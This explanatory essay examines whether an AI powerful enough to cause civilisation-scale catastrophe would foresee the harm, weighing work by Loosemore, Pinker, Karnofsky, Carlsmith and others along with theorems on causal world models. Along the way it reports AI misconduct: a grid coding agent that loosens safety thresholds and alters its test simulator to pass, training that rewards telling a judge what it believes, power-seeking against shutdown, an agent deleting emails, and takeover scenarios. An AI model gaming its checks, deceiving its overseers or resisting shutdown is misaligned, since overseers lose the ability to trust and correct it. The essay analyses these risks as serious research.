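# Whether the Power to Cause a Catastrophe Brings the Knowledge to Foresee It

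## What is the argument that a dangerous AI would foresee the harm it does?

The foresight argument is an objection to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by accident. In these warnings, people give a powerful AI an ordinary goal, and it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal in a way nobody had in mind. Those who object reply that an AI able to do so much damage would have to understand the world very well, so it would foresee the catastrophe and would not cause it by mistake.

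Everyone agrees that a badly made program can crash a car or wipe a database without knowing what it has done. The dispute is over civilisation-scale damage, which threatens the working of society worldwide or the survival of humanity. If the objection is right that any AI able to do such damage would foresee it, people who want to prevent disaster can concentrate on what AI systems aim at, because no system will cause the worst outcomes by accident. Otherwise, a system with harmless aims could still do the damage.

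### Slugs, a hedgehog and a dog

A gardener notices that holes appear in her lettuces after wet nights, along with silvery trails on the soil. Her *world model* is whatever she has learned that lets her predict how the garden will change, whether or not she acts. Some of it is only knowledge of what occurs together, such as trails and holes. But she also knows that removing the slugs would save lettuces, while wiping away the trails would not. A world model that can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened is a *causal model*. Anyone who wants to act needs one, because a person who knew only that trails and holes occur together might try to protect the lettuces by wiping away the trails.

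So she scatters poison pellets. The slugs die, which is *intended harm* because lettuces are her goal and dead slugs are her means to it. A hedgehog also eats some pellets and dies. Its death is a *side effect*, a result of an action that is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. She had read the packet's warning about hedgehogs before she used the pellets, so the hedgehog's death is *foreseen harm*, which she predicted but didn't aim at. Then the neighbour's dog squeezes through a gap in the fence, eats a mouthful and falls ill. She had never thought about the dog, so its illness is *unforeseen harm*.

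People often use "accident" both for side effects the agent foresaw and for those it didn't, and so does much of the debate about AI. An incidental catastrophe is one that arises as a side effect, whether or not the agent foresaw it. Strictly, the foresight argument denies only that an AI could cause such a catastrophe without foreseeing it.

### The three premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

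- Premise 1: An agent needs a rich causal model of the world to cause civilisation-scale damage.
- Premise 2: A causal model that rich also predicts the downstream harms of what the agent does.
- Premise 3: An agent able to make that prediction will make it, and use it, before acting.
- Conclusion: An AI able to cause civilisation-scale damage will not cause it unforeseen.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Each premise is somewhat plausible. In support of premise 1, killing slugs takes very little knowledge, but a civilisation has doctors, engineers and armies who respond when things go wrong, and it seems that an agent would have to know a lot about them to overcome them. Premise 2 relies on the idea that knowing how to produce one effect helps in understanding others. Someone who understands how a poison kills slugs already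 partly understands what it does to a dog. Premise 3 seems to describe what a sensible agent would do, since side effects can ruin its own plans. But the gardener may have known that dogs eat anything, that the pellets were poisonous and that the fence had a gap, and still not have put these facts together until a dog was poisoned.

In premise 3, to "use" a prediction means to take it into account in a decision, and an agent can do that and still go ahead. The gardener weighed what she knew about hedgehogs and scattered the pellets anyway. So even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't show that the agent is safe. It rules out catastrophes the agent did not foresee, but not ones it foresaw or intended. To show that the agent is safe, the argument must also assume that an agent which foresees a disaster will avoid it. The argument's best-known defenders make that assumption too, and they don't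 always separate it from the rest of the argument.

### Its defenders

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014), recounts a dispute that produced an early version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had imagined a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. A superhuman AI with the goal of producing whatever this network classes as a smile might tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, who had written on superintelligent machines, answered in 2006 that the story assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore thought this quite reasonable. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of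 AI Motivation*, the version of his paper posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, he also took it to be the majority opinion among lay people.

Loosemore's own main target was a scenario in which an AI, told to maximise human happiness, rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He saw a "glaring inconsistency" between an AI clever enough to be unstoppable and one that believes benevolence might involve forcing people into jars against their will. If a person proposed the plan, most of us would question that person's sanity. Elsewhere he has argued that a system so confused about what "happiness" means would be confused about much else, including how to avoid damaging itself, and would never have become powerful. This adds a reason why power and understanding should arrive together, namely that a system has to get a great many things right to become powerful.

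In the paper's central argument, Loosemore contends that the frightening scenarios presuppose a machine that stores explicit statements about the world, derives plans from them, and treats its conclusions as beyond question. He calls this last feature the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes. It would know that its more abstract concepts have blurry edges, that new information overturns old, that its probabilities contain errors, that engineers keep revising its reasoning engine, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short. When its programmers protest that the jar plan must be one of these mistakes, it could not coherently answer that it doesn't care. Faced with the contradiction, it would redesign itself to take in as much context as possible, more as a human mind does.

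This gives premise 3 some support, because an agent aware of its own fallibility has a reason to check again before doing anything drastic. But an agent can know that it makes mistakes without knowing where it makes them. The gardener could have agreed that she often overlooks things and still not thought of the dog. The point about cutting searches short even counts against the premise, since an agent that stops searching early may stop before it finds the harm. Loosemore also says that about seven billion minds of the context-sensitive kind he recommends already exist, but these are human beings, who often do harm by oversight.

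The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He describes the standard stories, in which an AI assigned to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or an AI assigned to make paper clips turns all the matter within reach into paper clips, including human bodies. He writes that these scenarios refute themselves because they assume people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume an AI "so brilliant" that it can transmute elements and rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

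Only the half about the AI belongs to the foresight argument. The half about people concerns engineers and institutions, and Pinker supports it by noting that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents in rich societies have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. One could accept either half and reject the other.

Pinker adds that engineers could not build an intelligent AI and forget to give it the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability is intelligence, as is the ability to work out what a speaker means. This moves his argument from foresight to safety. In his dam example, the AI floods a town "not caring about the people who drowned", but a machine can fail to care about them without having misunderstood anything. It has treated the town as the gardener treated the hedgehog.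 The charge of imbecility applies only if the machine did not know that the water would reach the houses.

### The reply about values

The best-known reply to the argument disputes that step. Its supporters grant the AI full understanding. They picture a genie that understands what the wisher wants better than the wisher does, and point out that this doesn't show whether the genie wants the same thing. On their view, the AI knows what people want but isn't motivated by that knowledge.

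The natural response is to give the AI the aim of making paper clips *in the way that we intend*. Supporters of the reply answer that somebody has to build that aim into an early version of the system, which understands too little to interpret the instruction for itself. If the builders get the aim slightly wrong, the system may later understand the error but have no reason to correct it, because it judges every possible correction by the aim it already has.

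Yudkowsky made much the same point against Hibbard in a passage that Loosemore quotes. People imagine a ghost in the machine, he wrote, that reads through its own code and sets aside whatever looks like a mistake. Even an AI built to satisfy its programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objected that an AI with a duty to consult its programmers first would break that duty by rewiring them before asking. The objection is fair against that design, but it assumes that the duty to consult was programmed correctly, which the other side doubts.

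Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives a version of the argument for AI systems trained by trial and error. A human judge rewards an AI for good answers and marks it down for bad ones. Occasionally the judge is wrong, and the AI loses marks for an honest answer but gains them for one that fits the judge's mistaken belief. Over many rounds, a system that follows the rule "say what the judge will believe" outscores one that follows "tell the truth", so training favours the first rule even though everyone involved wanted the second. Karnofsky compares this to natural selection, which rewarded humans only for reproducing but produced creatures that chase status and pleasure and invented birth control.

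In an appendix, Karnofsky asks how an AI could be smart enough to defeat humanity and dumb enough to pursue a silly aim. His main answer is that plenty of smart people have goals about as arbitrary, such as fame or lots of sex. He refers readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents it, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want.

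This reply seems right as an answer to the claim that a brilliant AI must be a *safe* AI. A strange goal is not a factual error, so no amount of knowledge about the world will show that it is mistaken. But the reply doesn't dispute the three premises. The danger Karnofsky describes depends on an AI with plenty of foresight, since a system can't cater to a judge's mistakes without predicting them. He says near the start that he considers something that aims for the wrong states of the world much more dangerous than something that does incidental or accidental damage. That is a judgement about which risk is bigger, and it doesn't settle whether a civilisation-scale accident can happen at all.

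The orthogonality thesis doesn't help here either. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* explains "intelligence" in the thesis as something like the ability to solve problems effectively given limited knowledge and resources. The thesis is about how that ability combines with goals, not how much an agent must know before it can do a given amount of damage. The genie reply skips that question by assuming the AI has all the knowledge from the start, so it addresses the hedgehog case but not the dog case.

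### Whether the knowledge has to be there

Some of the best reasons to doubt the argument are in Pinker's own chapter. A few pages before he calls the accident stories self-refuting, he attacks the idea that intelligence is a single, all-purpose ability. He calls it "a contraption of gadgets", made up of modules that hold knowledge of how to pursue various goals in various domains. Different problems need different kinds of knowledge, and a real system has to acquire its knowledge one domain at a time. He describes the AI of 2019 as a set of idiot savants.

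If intelligence is like that, a system could be both brilliant and imbecilic without contradiction. It could have an excellent module for chemistry and next to nothing for how towns, crops or people depend on each other. The same pages also give a reason to doubt premise 2. Pinker mocks the idea of an AI resembling Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that computes the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle, and he says no machine will ever be like that. If he is right, no machine will foresee everything its actions lead to, and it is an open question whether it would foresee a catastrophe.

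Pinker could make the chapter consistent by saying that the stories require a universally powerful AI, that such an AI would understand what it was doing, and that the modular systems we can actually build are too weak to matter. He does say that an AI seeking power without human cooperation would remain an impotent brain in a vat. But this defence works only if a system with knowledge in a few domains can't do civilisation-scale damage. That is premise 1 again, and he doesn't argue for it separately.

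The definition of "superintelligent" can also make premise 2 close to a truism. Many writers use the word for a system that far exceeds human beings in virtually every domain of interest, and such a system would by definition be better than we are at predicting side effects. But this definition doesn't settle whether an AI must be superintelligent *in that sense* to be dangerous.

The LessWrong post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* asks why an AI cobbled together from "shallow insights", with no explicit goals in its design, would try to clarify its goals and fix them in place. In the comments, one person reports having concluded that narrow AIs with no urge to stabilise their values could still destroy humanity. Another expects that any "narrow" AI capable of that would be competent in so many domains that it would count as goal-directed. The reply was that "Just being versed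 in nanotech could be enough", and that exotic physics or any number of other narrow fields might do as well. The second commenter partly concedes the point, but finds it implausible that we would naturally call such an event a catastrophe caused by AI, since it would mainly be a nanotechnology or physics experiment going wrong with a bit of help from AI.

The concession matters more than the label, because if a system that knows one field can help to bring about the end of civilisation, premise 1 is false of that system, whatever we call the disaster. The label does draw attention to the people running the experiment, who might have the foresight that their tool lacks. Still, neither side gave an actual case, so the exchange leaves us with two opposing intuitions. The research group AI Impacts, in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, leans towards the first commenter when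 it lists, among the ways AI might destroy humanity, highly destructive technologies within reach of minds slightly more intelligent than humans "in certain respects". The entry is about AI systems that intend harm. But if superiority in certain respects is enough to destroy humanity, foreseeing that outcome may require superiority in other respects, and someone would have to show that a system with the first kind of superiority would also have the second.

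Participants in the same discussion also address the other premises. One says that an agent has to build a model of the world to predict the consequences of its possible actions, which is roughly how the foresight argument assumes agents work. Another mentions bees, which stockpile enough honey to survive the winter without knowing anything about winter, because evolution selected for the behavior. A third asks why an artificial agent should use its full potential at all. This commenter argues that general intelligence is only a capacity and that something has to supply the incentive to use it; a human infant without any drives would have the same capacity and leave it idle. This directly challenges premise 3, because an AI with a narrow task may have every fact it needs to predict a disaster and nothing that prompts it to do so. A disaster would usually interfere with the task, which would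 give the AI a reason to predict it, but not if the task is over before the harm arrives.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is a claim about what destruction requires, so it would be refuted by one clear case of a person, program or blind process doing civilisation-scale damage while knowing only how to produce some narrow effect. We have no disaster on that scale to examine, and the value of smaller cases as evidence depends on whether they differ from large ones in anything besides size. It would help to compare the knowledge needed to cause destruction deliberately with the knowledge needed to cause it by accident. Possible support for the premise comes from theorems about what an agent must have learned about its surroundings if it performs well across many tasks. Their relevance depends on how wide the range of tasks has to be before they apply, and whether a dangerous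 AI would have to cover that range.

The evidence that bears on premise 2 comes from the study of prediction. Testing the premise requires cases in which people knew the mechanisms but still could not predict the results, and some understanding of whether more knowledge or computing power would have helped. Imperfect prediction is not enough to refute the premise. The gardener didn't have to predict which dog would come through the fence, or on what day; thinking "some animal might eat these" would have been enough. An AI could likewise foresee that a catastrophe was likely even if it was wrong about all the details.

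Premise 3 is about behaviour, so it can be tested on existing AI systems. A tester can ask a system what would follow from some action and, on another occasion, give it a job in which that action is convenient. If the system answers correctly but takes the action anyway, it may not have consulted what it knew, which counts against premise 3, or it may have consulted it and gone ahead regardless, as in the genie's case, which is consistent with the premise. A reminder can help to distinguish these explanations. If a neutral mention of the consequence, with no instruction to avoid it, changes what the system does, then the system probably had the knowledge but wasn't using it.

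## Does deliberate catastrophe take more knowledge than accidental catastrophe?

The foresight argument is about accidents, in which the agent isn't trying to get past anyone's defences. Premise 1 seems most plausible when we picture a deliberate attacker, who has to get past everyone defending the civilisation they want to bring down.

### Two ways to cause a blackout

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an AI coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on how many outages occur and on whether its code passes regular simulator tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now keeps running through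 faults that should have shut part of it down, and one of them could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

Now suppose a saboteur wants to black out a whole continent for months. The saboteur has to predict much more than the agent does.

| What it must predict | Saboteur | Agent cutting the outage count |
|---|---|---|
| What looser thresholds do to the outage count | Only to hide the sabotage | Yes |
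| Whether the change will pass the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Which faults will then damage equipment | Yes | No |
| How the failure will spread to other regions | Yes | No |
| What operators will do to stop it | Yes | No |
| How fast crews can restore power, and what would delay them | Yes | No |

The facts about the grid in the last four rows matter just as much in the accident. If the failure doesn't spread, there is no continental blackout, whoever started it. But the saboteur has to know these facts because it chooses its action to cause the blackout, whereas the agent in the accident chooses the same action for another reason and happens to cause the blackout.

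An accidental catastrophe takes less knowledge than a deliberate one, but more luck. The saboteur's extra knowledge makes success more likely, because a saboteur who expects operators to cut off the failing region can have a response ready. An agent that loosens thresholds without understanding the grid has no plan to keep the blackout going, and will probably cause a small blackout or none at all.

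*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes a short calculation that helps show how wrong an agent must be to choose a catastrophe. Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest score, and every available action's score is within ε of its true value to people. Then the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the best action's true value is at most ε above its score, which is no higher than the chosen action's score, which is at most ε above that action's true value. A catastrophically bad choice therefore requires a very large error in the score of at least one action. The error may arise because the score leaves out something people care about, or because the agent has predicted badly.

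But the agent can make one enormous error while being right about nearly everything else. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the actions an optimiser chooses. The grid agent could make thousands of sound adjustments, and its operators would learn little from them about one that could cause a catastrophe.

### An agent that knows nothing

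Marklund and colleagues conclude from their example that catastrophe comes from competence rather than incompetence, which favours premise 1. An agent that acted at random might cause minor disruptions to the grid, but even writing a change that the engineers would accept would take considerable skill.

They build this idea into a mathematical model with two baselines. The first is the best expected result from an "uninformed" way of acting, which carries no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The second is the result when an agent that knows its environment skilfully pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold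 between the two baselines.

Their main theorem is that a fully informed agent can stay above the threshold only if its designers give it at least D/a bits of information about their preferences. D measures how far the threshold lies above the arbitrary-goal baseline, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest exact outcome if it tried. In a complex world, any exact outcome is very hard to bring about, so a is tiny and the number of bits is enormous. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though a second version relaxes this somewhat.

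This gives premise 1 less support than it seems to. The threshold can't be higher than the uninformed baseline, so the best uninformed behaviour avoids catastrophe by definition. The model therefore assumes, without proof, that ignorance is harmless. It also focuses on agents that know either everything or nothing about their environment, while an accident is most likely to come from an agent in between, which knows enough to get its code accepted but not enough to foresee what the code will do to the grid. Marklund and colleagues do study a restrained agent, and find that the right amount of restraint can produce better results than using no AI. But their restraint keeps the agent's behaviour close to an uninformed agent's without reducing its knowledge.

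### Carlsmith's conditions

Much of the writing about AI catastrophe deals with agents that know a great deal, because the scenario requires it. The most careful example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), considers AI systems that meet three conditions.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
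- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to show it what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith suggests a rough test of strategic awareness. The system should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it should use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but fails this test because its model covers only the board.

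Carlsmith needs these conditions because he argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so agents that plan will tend to seek it. That reasoning applies only to an agent that can represent what power would do for it. The broad world model is therefore part of how he defines the danger, not a finding about what destruction requires. The harm in his scenario is also intended, since the AI disempowers humanity as a means to its objective. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later at more than 10 percent. Critiques such as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reply that power, understood as the ability to achieve a range of goals, is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity. That dispute is about what well-informed agents would do, so it doesn't show what badly informed ones would do.

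However, Carlsmith gives a reason to worry less about accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep it when people intervene. With such an AI, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

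This is less reassuring the more power the AI already has. An outsider would need a lot of knowledge to gain control of a power grid, but the utility company gave the coding agent that control. Premise 1 seems much more plausible for an agent that starts with no power than for one that people have put in charge of something important.

The three conditions also don't have to hold of a single system. A person could supply the planning and the strategic awareness, and use an AI that has only the advanced capability. If that person wants a catastrophe, someone has foreseen it, even if the AI hasn't. But suppose a spy agency asks an AI that excels at breaking into networks to cut a rival country's power for an hour. The agency understands the politics and the AI understands the software, but neither foresees the catastrophe because neither knows that hospitals on three continents rely on the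 same software.

### Unintentional omnicide

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI might lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They group the intentional cases by who intends to kill: a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. All other cases count as unintentional.

Their unintentional scenario starts with language models taking over business correspondence. Robots become common, gain legal rights, and by 2030 join the workforce as legal persons. They soon produce and consume most of the world's goods, and humans lose their influence as customers and voters. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases. Humans protest without effect, and within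 a few years most of the survivors starve.

Very little of this requires anyone to understand the whole process. A landowner who replaces wheat with solar panels only needs to know that the panels pay better. Still, this is a poor example of an unforeseen catastrophe, because people can see the food running out. Critch and Tsimerman say that many people accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. The harm is foreseen but not intended, like the hedgehog's death. "Unintentional" in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy covers both foreseen and unforeseen harm, so this scenario could happen even if the foresight argument is entirely correct.

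*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) separates deliberate from accidental catastrophe. It uses the term "latent risk" for harm that many people cause together without knowing it, and notes that people can stay ignorant long enough to cause such harm only if the damage is indirect or delayed. Its examples are asbestos and fossil fuels. People burned coal and oil on a huge scale for decades before realising that this contributed to climate change. They knew how to run an engine, and that was enough to alter the planet's climate. This is evidence that narrow knowledge can have worldwide effects, but the effects came slowly, and people found out while there was still time to act.

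### Why most accidents stay small

The best defence of premise 1 rests on that opportunity to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of protection. First, people prevent many disasters by avoiding or discouraging visibly harmful activities. Second, when something goes wrong, they cooperate to stop it from spreading. Third, humanity has some protection even against a disaster that spreads worldwide, because people are scattered over the planet, with some groups cut off from outside contact for months and others holding years of stored food. A saboteur can study these protections and look for ways round them, whereas an accident gets past them only if it happens to be fast, large or well hidden enough.

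In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if it fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They couldn't rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, or from vast quantities of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. But the diseases would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and somebody would have to make the gases without being stopped.

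Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". He thinks an AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, control the relevant physical systems, and be able to persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep running without human support. But his team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, so the scenarios they built were deliberate plans. Requiring the objective also excludes accidents from the start. The practical obstacles are better evidence for his claim, because they apply to accidents too. If an AI's mistake shuts down the power stations and chip factories it depends on, the AI stops as well and can't pursue the survivors.

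Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue more generally that, barring extraordinary bad luck, a catastrophe can kill everyone directly only if it is present everywhere people could live, travels with them wherever they go, or has someone behind it who is trying to reach them all. So an accident could in principle cause extinction, but only in a few ways, such as through a poison that spread through the whole atmosphere or a deadly disease that people carried everywhere before they fell ill.

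All of this assumes that people respond reasonably well. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that they may not. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He observes that stories of AI takeover usually feature a brilliant AI because they assume a fairly competent civilisation for it to defeat. He asks instead whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that responds badly to new technology. In one of his examples, a bug at OpenAI reversed a reward signal, so that training pushed a model towards the most sexually explicit text it could produce, and the team slept through the whole run. In another, the director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email account. It began deleting messages, and she could not stop it until she ran to her computer. Kendiukhov imagines the same carelessness on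 a larger scale, with governments ordering companies to switch off safety measures and companies rejecting precautions that add 2 percent to their costs.

If he is right about how people would respond, an agent needs less knowledge to do the same damage, whether or not it intends to. But his main scenario still involves deliberate sabotage, though by less brilliant saboteurs than usual. The AI systems in it are slightly better than humans in the relevant fields, and they work with human sympathisers on a "supervirus". And in both incidents above, people eventually stepped in or noticed, and the damage stayed small.

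### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A commenter on Kendiukhov's post points out that AI systems of limited ability seem much less likely to kill everyone, but could still cause a huge range of disasters that would wreck chip factories and research laboratories and leave some people alive. The foresight argument has to cover those disasters too, because damage can be civilisation-scale without killing everyone. Vermeer and his team deliberately left them out, since a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reviews the causes of human extinction and finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly wipe us out, but treats all of them as well worth preventing.

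Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) note in *No Place to Hide?* that a global catastrophe most commonly means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within months or years. That would be roughly 800 million deaths, which could leave more than seven billion people alive. Isolated communities make extinction difficult, but they do little to prevent a disaster of this size because most people don't live in them. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient and found that isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation all help, but that no place is resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Cities depend on constant deliveries, and a long enough blackout would disrupt food storage, food transport and the fertiliser supply.

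A geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the Sun, might cause such a blackout. The Sun has no model of the world, so causing the damage doesn't in itself require a rich causal model. A defender of premise 1 can reasonably answer that the Sun is enormous, and that an AI would need knowledge to make up for its lack of size. But other people may already have supplied both the knowledge and the destructive power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a nuclear war that begins because a faulty early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. The system has no knowledge of cities, missiles or nuclear winter. People designed the weapons and the procedures for launching them, and a mistaken signal would be enough to set them off. No nuclear war has started this way, so the example doesn't clearly refute premise 1, but it is hard to see what further knowledge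 the system would need.

### One attempt and many

Premise 1 also looks stronger when we consider a single attempt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. They use the formula to decide where to spend money on protection, but we can also apply it to a single careless act by an AI.

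Suppose, for illustration, that c and g are each one in a thousand and e is one in a hundred. A single act then has a one in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe and a one in a hundred million chance of causing extinction. If AI systems perform a million independent acts of this kind, the chance of at least one global catastrophe rises to about 63 percent, and the chance of extinction to about 1 percent. A saboteur with one attempt needs knowledge to have a good chance of success, but a large number of careless systems could cause the same catastrophe even if no single system is likely to.

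The million should include only acts by systems in a position to do great damage, because most acts have essentially no chance of causing a catastrophe. The acts are also not really independent. After a small blackout, engineers look for the cause and change the rules, which makes the next one less likely. That should keep the true figure well below 63 percent, as long as the failures come one at a time. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may happen together if essential institutions rely on the same AI models. If a hundred utilities used the same coding agent, it could loosen the thresholds on all their grids in the same week, before any of them had a blackout to learn from.

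## What do the mathematical results say a capable agent must know?

If an agent can black out a continent without understanding the grid, premise 1 isn't true of every agent. It could still be true of agents that are good at many things, because doing well across a wide range of tasks might require learning how their surroundings work. Researchers have proved several theorems about what an agent must have learned to perform at a given level, whatever its design or training.

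### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were true in its ordinary sense, anything able to control a power grid would contain a model of power grids. That would partly support the argument that the power to cause a catastrophe brings the knowledge to foresee it.

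Conant and Ashby proved much less than that. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem establishes only that one of the best possible regulators follows a fixed rule, which assigns a definite response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby treated this rule as the model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may assign the same response to every state. Suppose the best way to keep a greenhouse warm is to leave the heater on low all year. A heater fixed at that setting would then be a good regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's standard, a model of the greenhouse.

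The glued heater works only while conditions stay as they are. If someone replaces the glass or moves the greenhouse to another country, the heater will probably fail. A regulator that still did well after any such change would seem to need to know something about what keeps a greenhouse warm.

### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt turn this thought into a theorem. They describe the world with a mathematical causal model, which is a set of variables with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and a table of probabilities for how each effect responds to its causes. An agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision, and receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

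Now suppose someone intervenes in this world by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, swapping its "yes" and "no", or choosing at random among such changes. The agent is told what the change is but can't practise before it decides again. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best average score possible in the changed world. The theorem requires a limit on this gap, called a regret bound, to hold after every such intervention on any of the variables.

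Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is always zero, an observer can reconstruct the arrows and the probabilities from its choices alone. This works in almost every world that meets their conditions. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model. This model may lack some of the weaker causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

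Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused some side effects, so the old links between symptoms and risk no longer hold. She can't experiment on the patients to learn the new links, so to judge their risks well from the first day, she must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

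The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small numerical example, restated here with slugs in place of its abstract variables. Each evening an agent forecasts whether slugs will come, and scores a point if it is right. On dry evenings, slugs stay away with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure tells the agent that, on a dry evening, she will do nothing with probability q and otherwise put slugs on the lettuces by hand.

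A forecast of "no slugs" is then right with probability 0.7q, and a forecast of "slugs" is right with probability 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal when q is 5/7, so a perfect agent forecasts slugs below that value and no slugs above it. The experimenter tries many values of q, sees that the forecast changes at 5/7, and works back to 0.7. She does the same for wet evenings, this time threatening to remove the slugs by hand, and finds that they stay away with probability only 0.1. Since the two figures differ, she also learns that rain affects slugs. She has inferred all of this from the agent's forecasts, and she can go on to find what affects rain, and so on back through the causes.

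Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a learned causal model. They are responding to a common worry that machine learning offers competence without understanding. The program AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but has not improved our understanding of how they fold. Richens and Everitt think a system can be competent without understanding only if it doesn't have to cope with much change.

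This supports premise 1 for any agent that is robust in Richens and Everitt's sense, but their standard is very high. The grid agent in the last section did well on its usual grid and in its usual simulator. It didn't have to keep outages low after an arbitrary change to any part of the grid, and it probably would have failed to do so. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer kinds of change would still have some causal knowledge, though less complete.

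The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls it unnatural that the agent receives the intervention directly as an input, since a real agent would have to detect the change through its senses. Richens and Everitt make the good point that coping with a change is harder when the agent has to discover it, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

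### Side effects that never touch the score

The observer in these proofs recovers only the part of the world that affects the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. Suppose the gardener's utility is the number of lettuces she harvests. Rain affects slugs and slugs affect lettuces, so a gardener who could cope with any change would have to know about both. The pellets also make the neighbour's dog ill, but its illness doesn't affect the lettuces, so she could have zero regret in every possible version of her garden without knowing about the dog. Ceriscioli and Mohan say that such variables don't influence the decision task and that their algorithm would ignore them.

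This is a serious gap in the support for premise 2, which is about downstream harms. The theorem requires only that a robust agent know about the side effects that affect whether it achieves its goal, as the dog's illness would if the neighbour tore up the lettuces in response.

Civilisation-scale damage would interfere with almost any lasting goal, so a defender of premise 2 could reply that it nearly always affects the agent's performance on its own task. But a task may end before the harm arrives. Suppose the grid agent is scored on the number of outages this quarter. A blackout this quarter would raise that number, so a robust agent would have to know what causes one. Later blackouts wouldn't affect the score, and neither would deaths in hospitals that lose power, even if they happened this quarter.

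### Agents that act on the world

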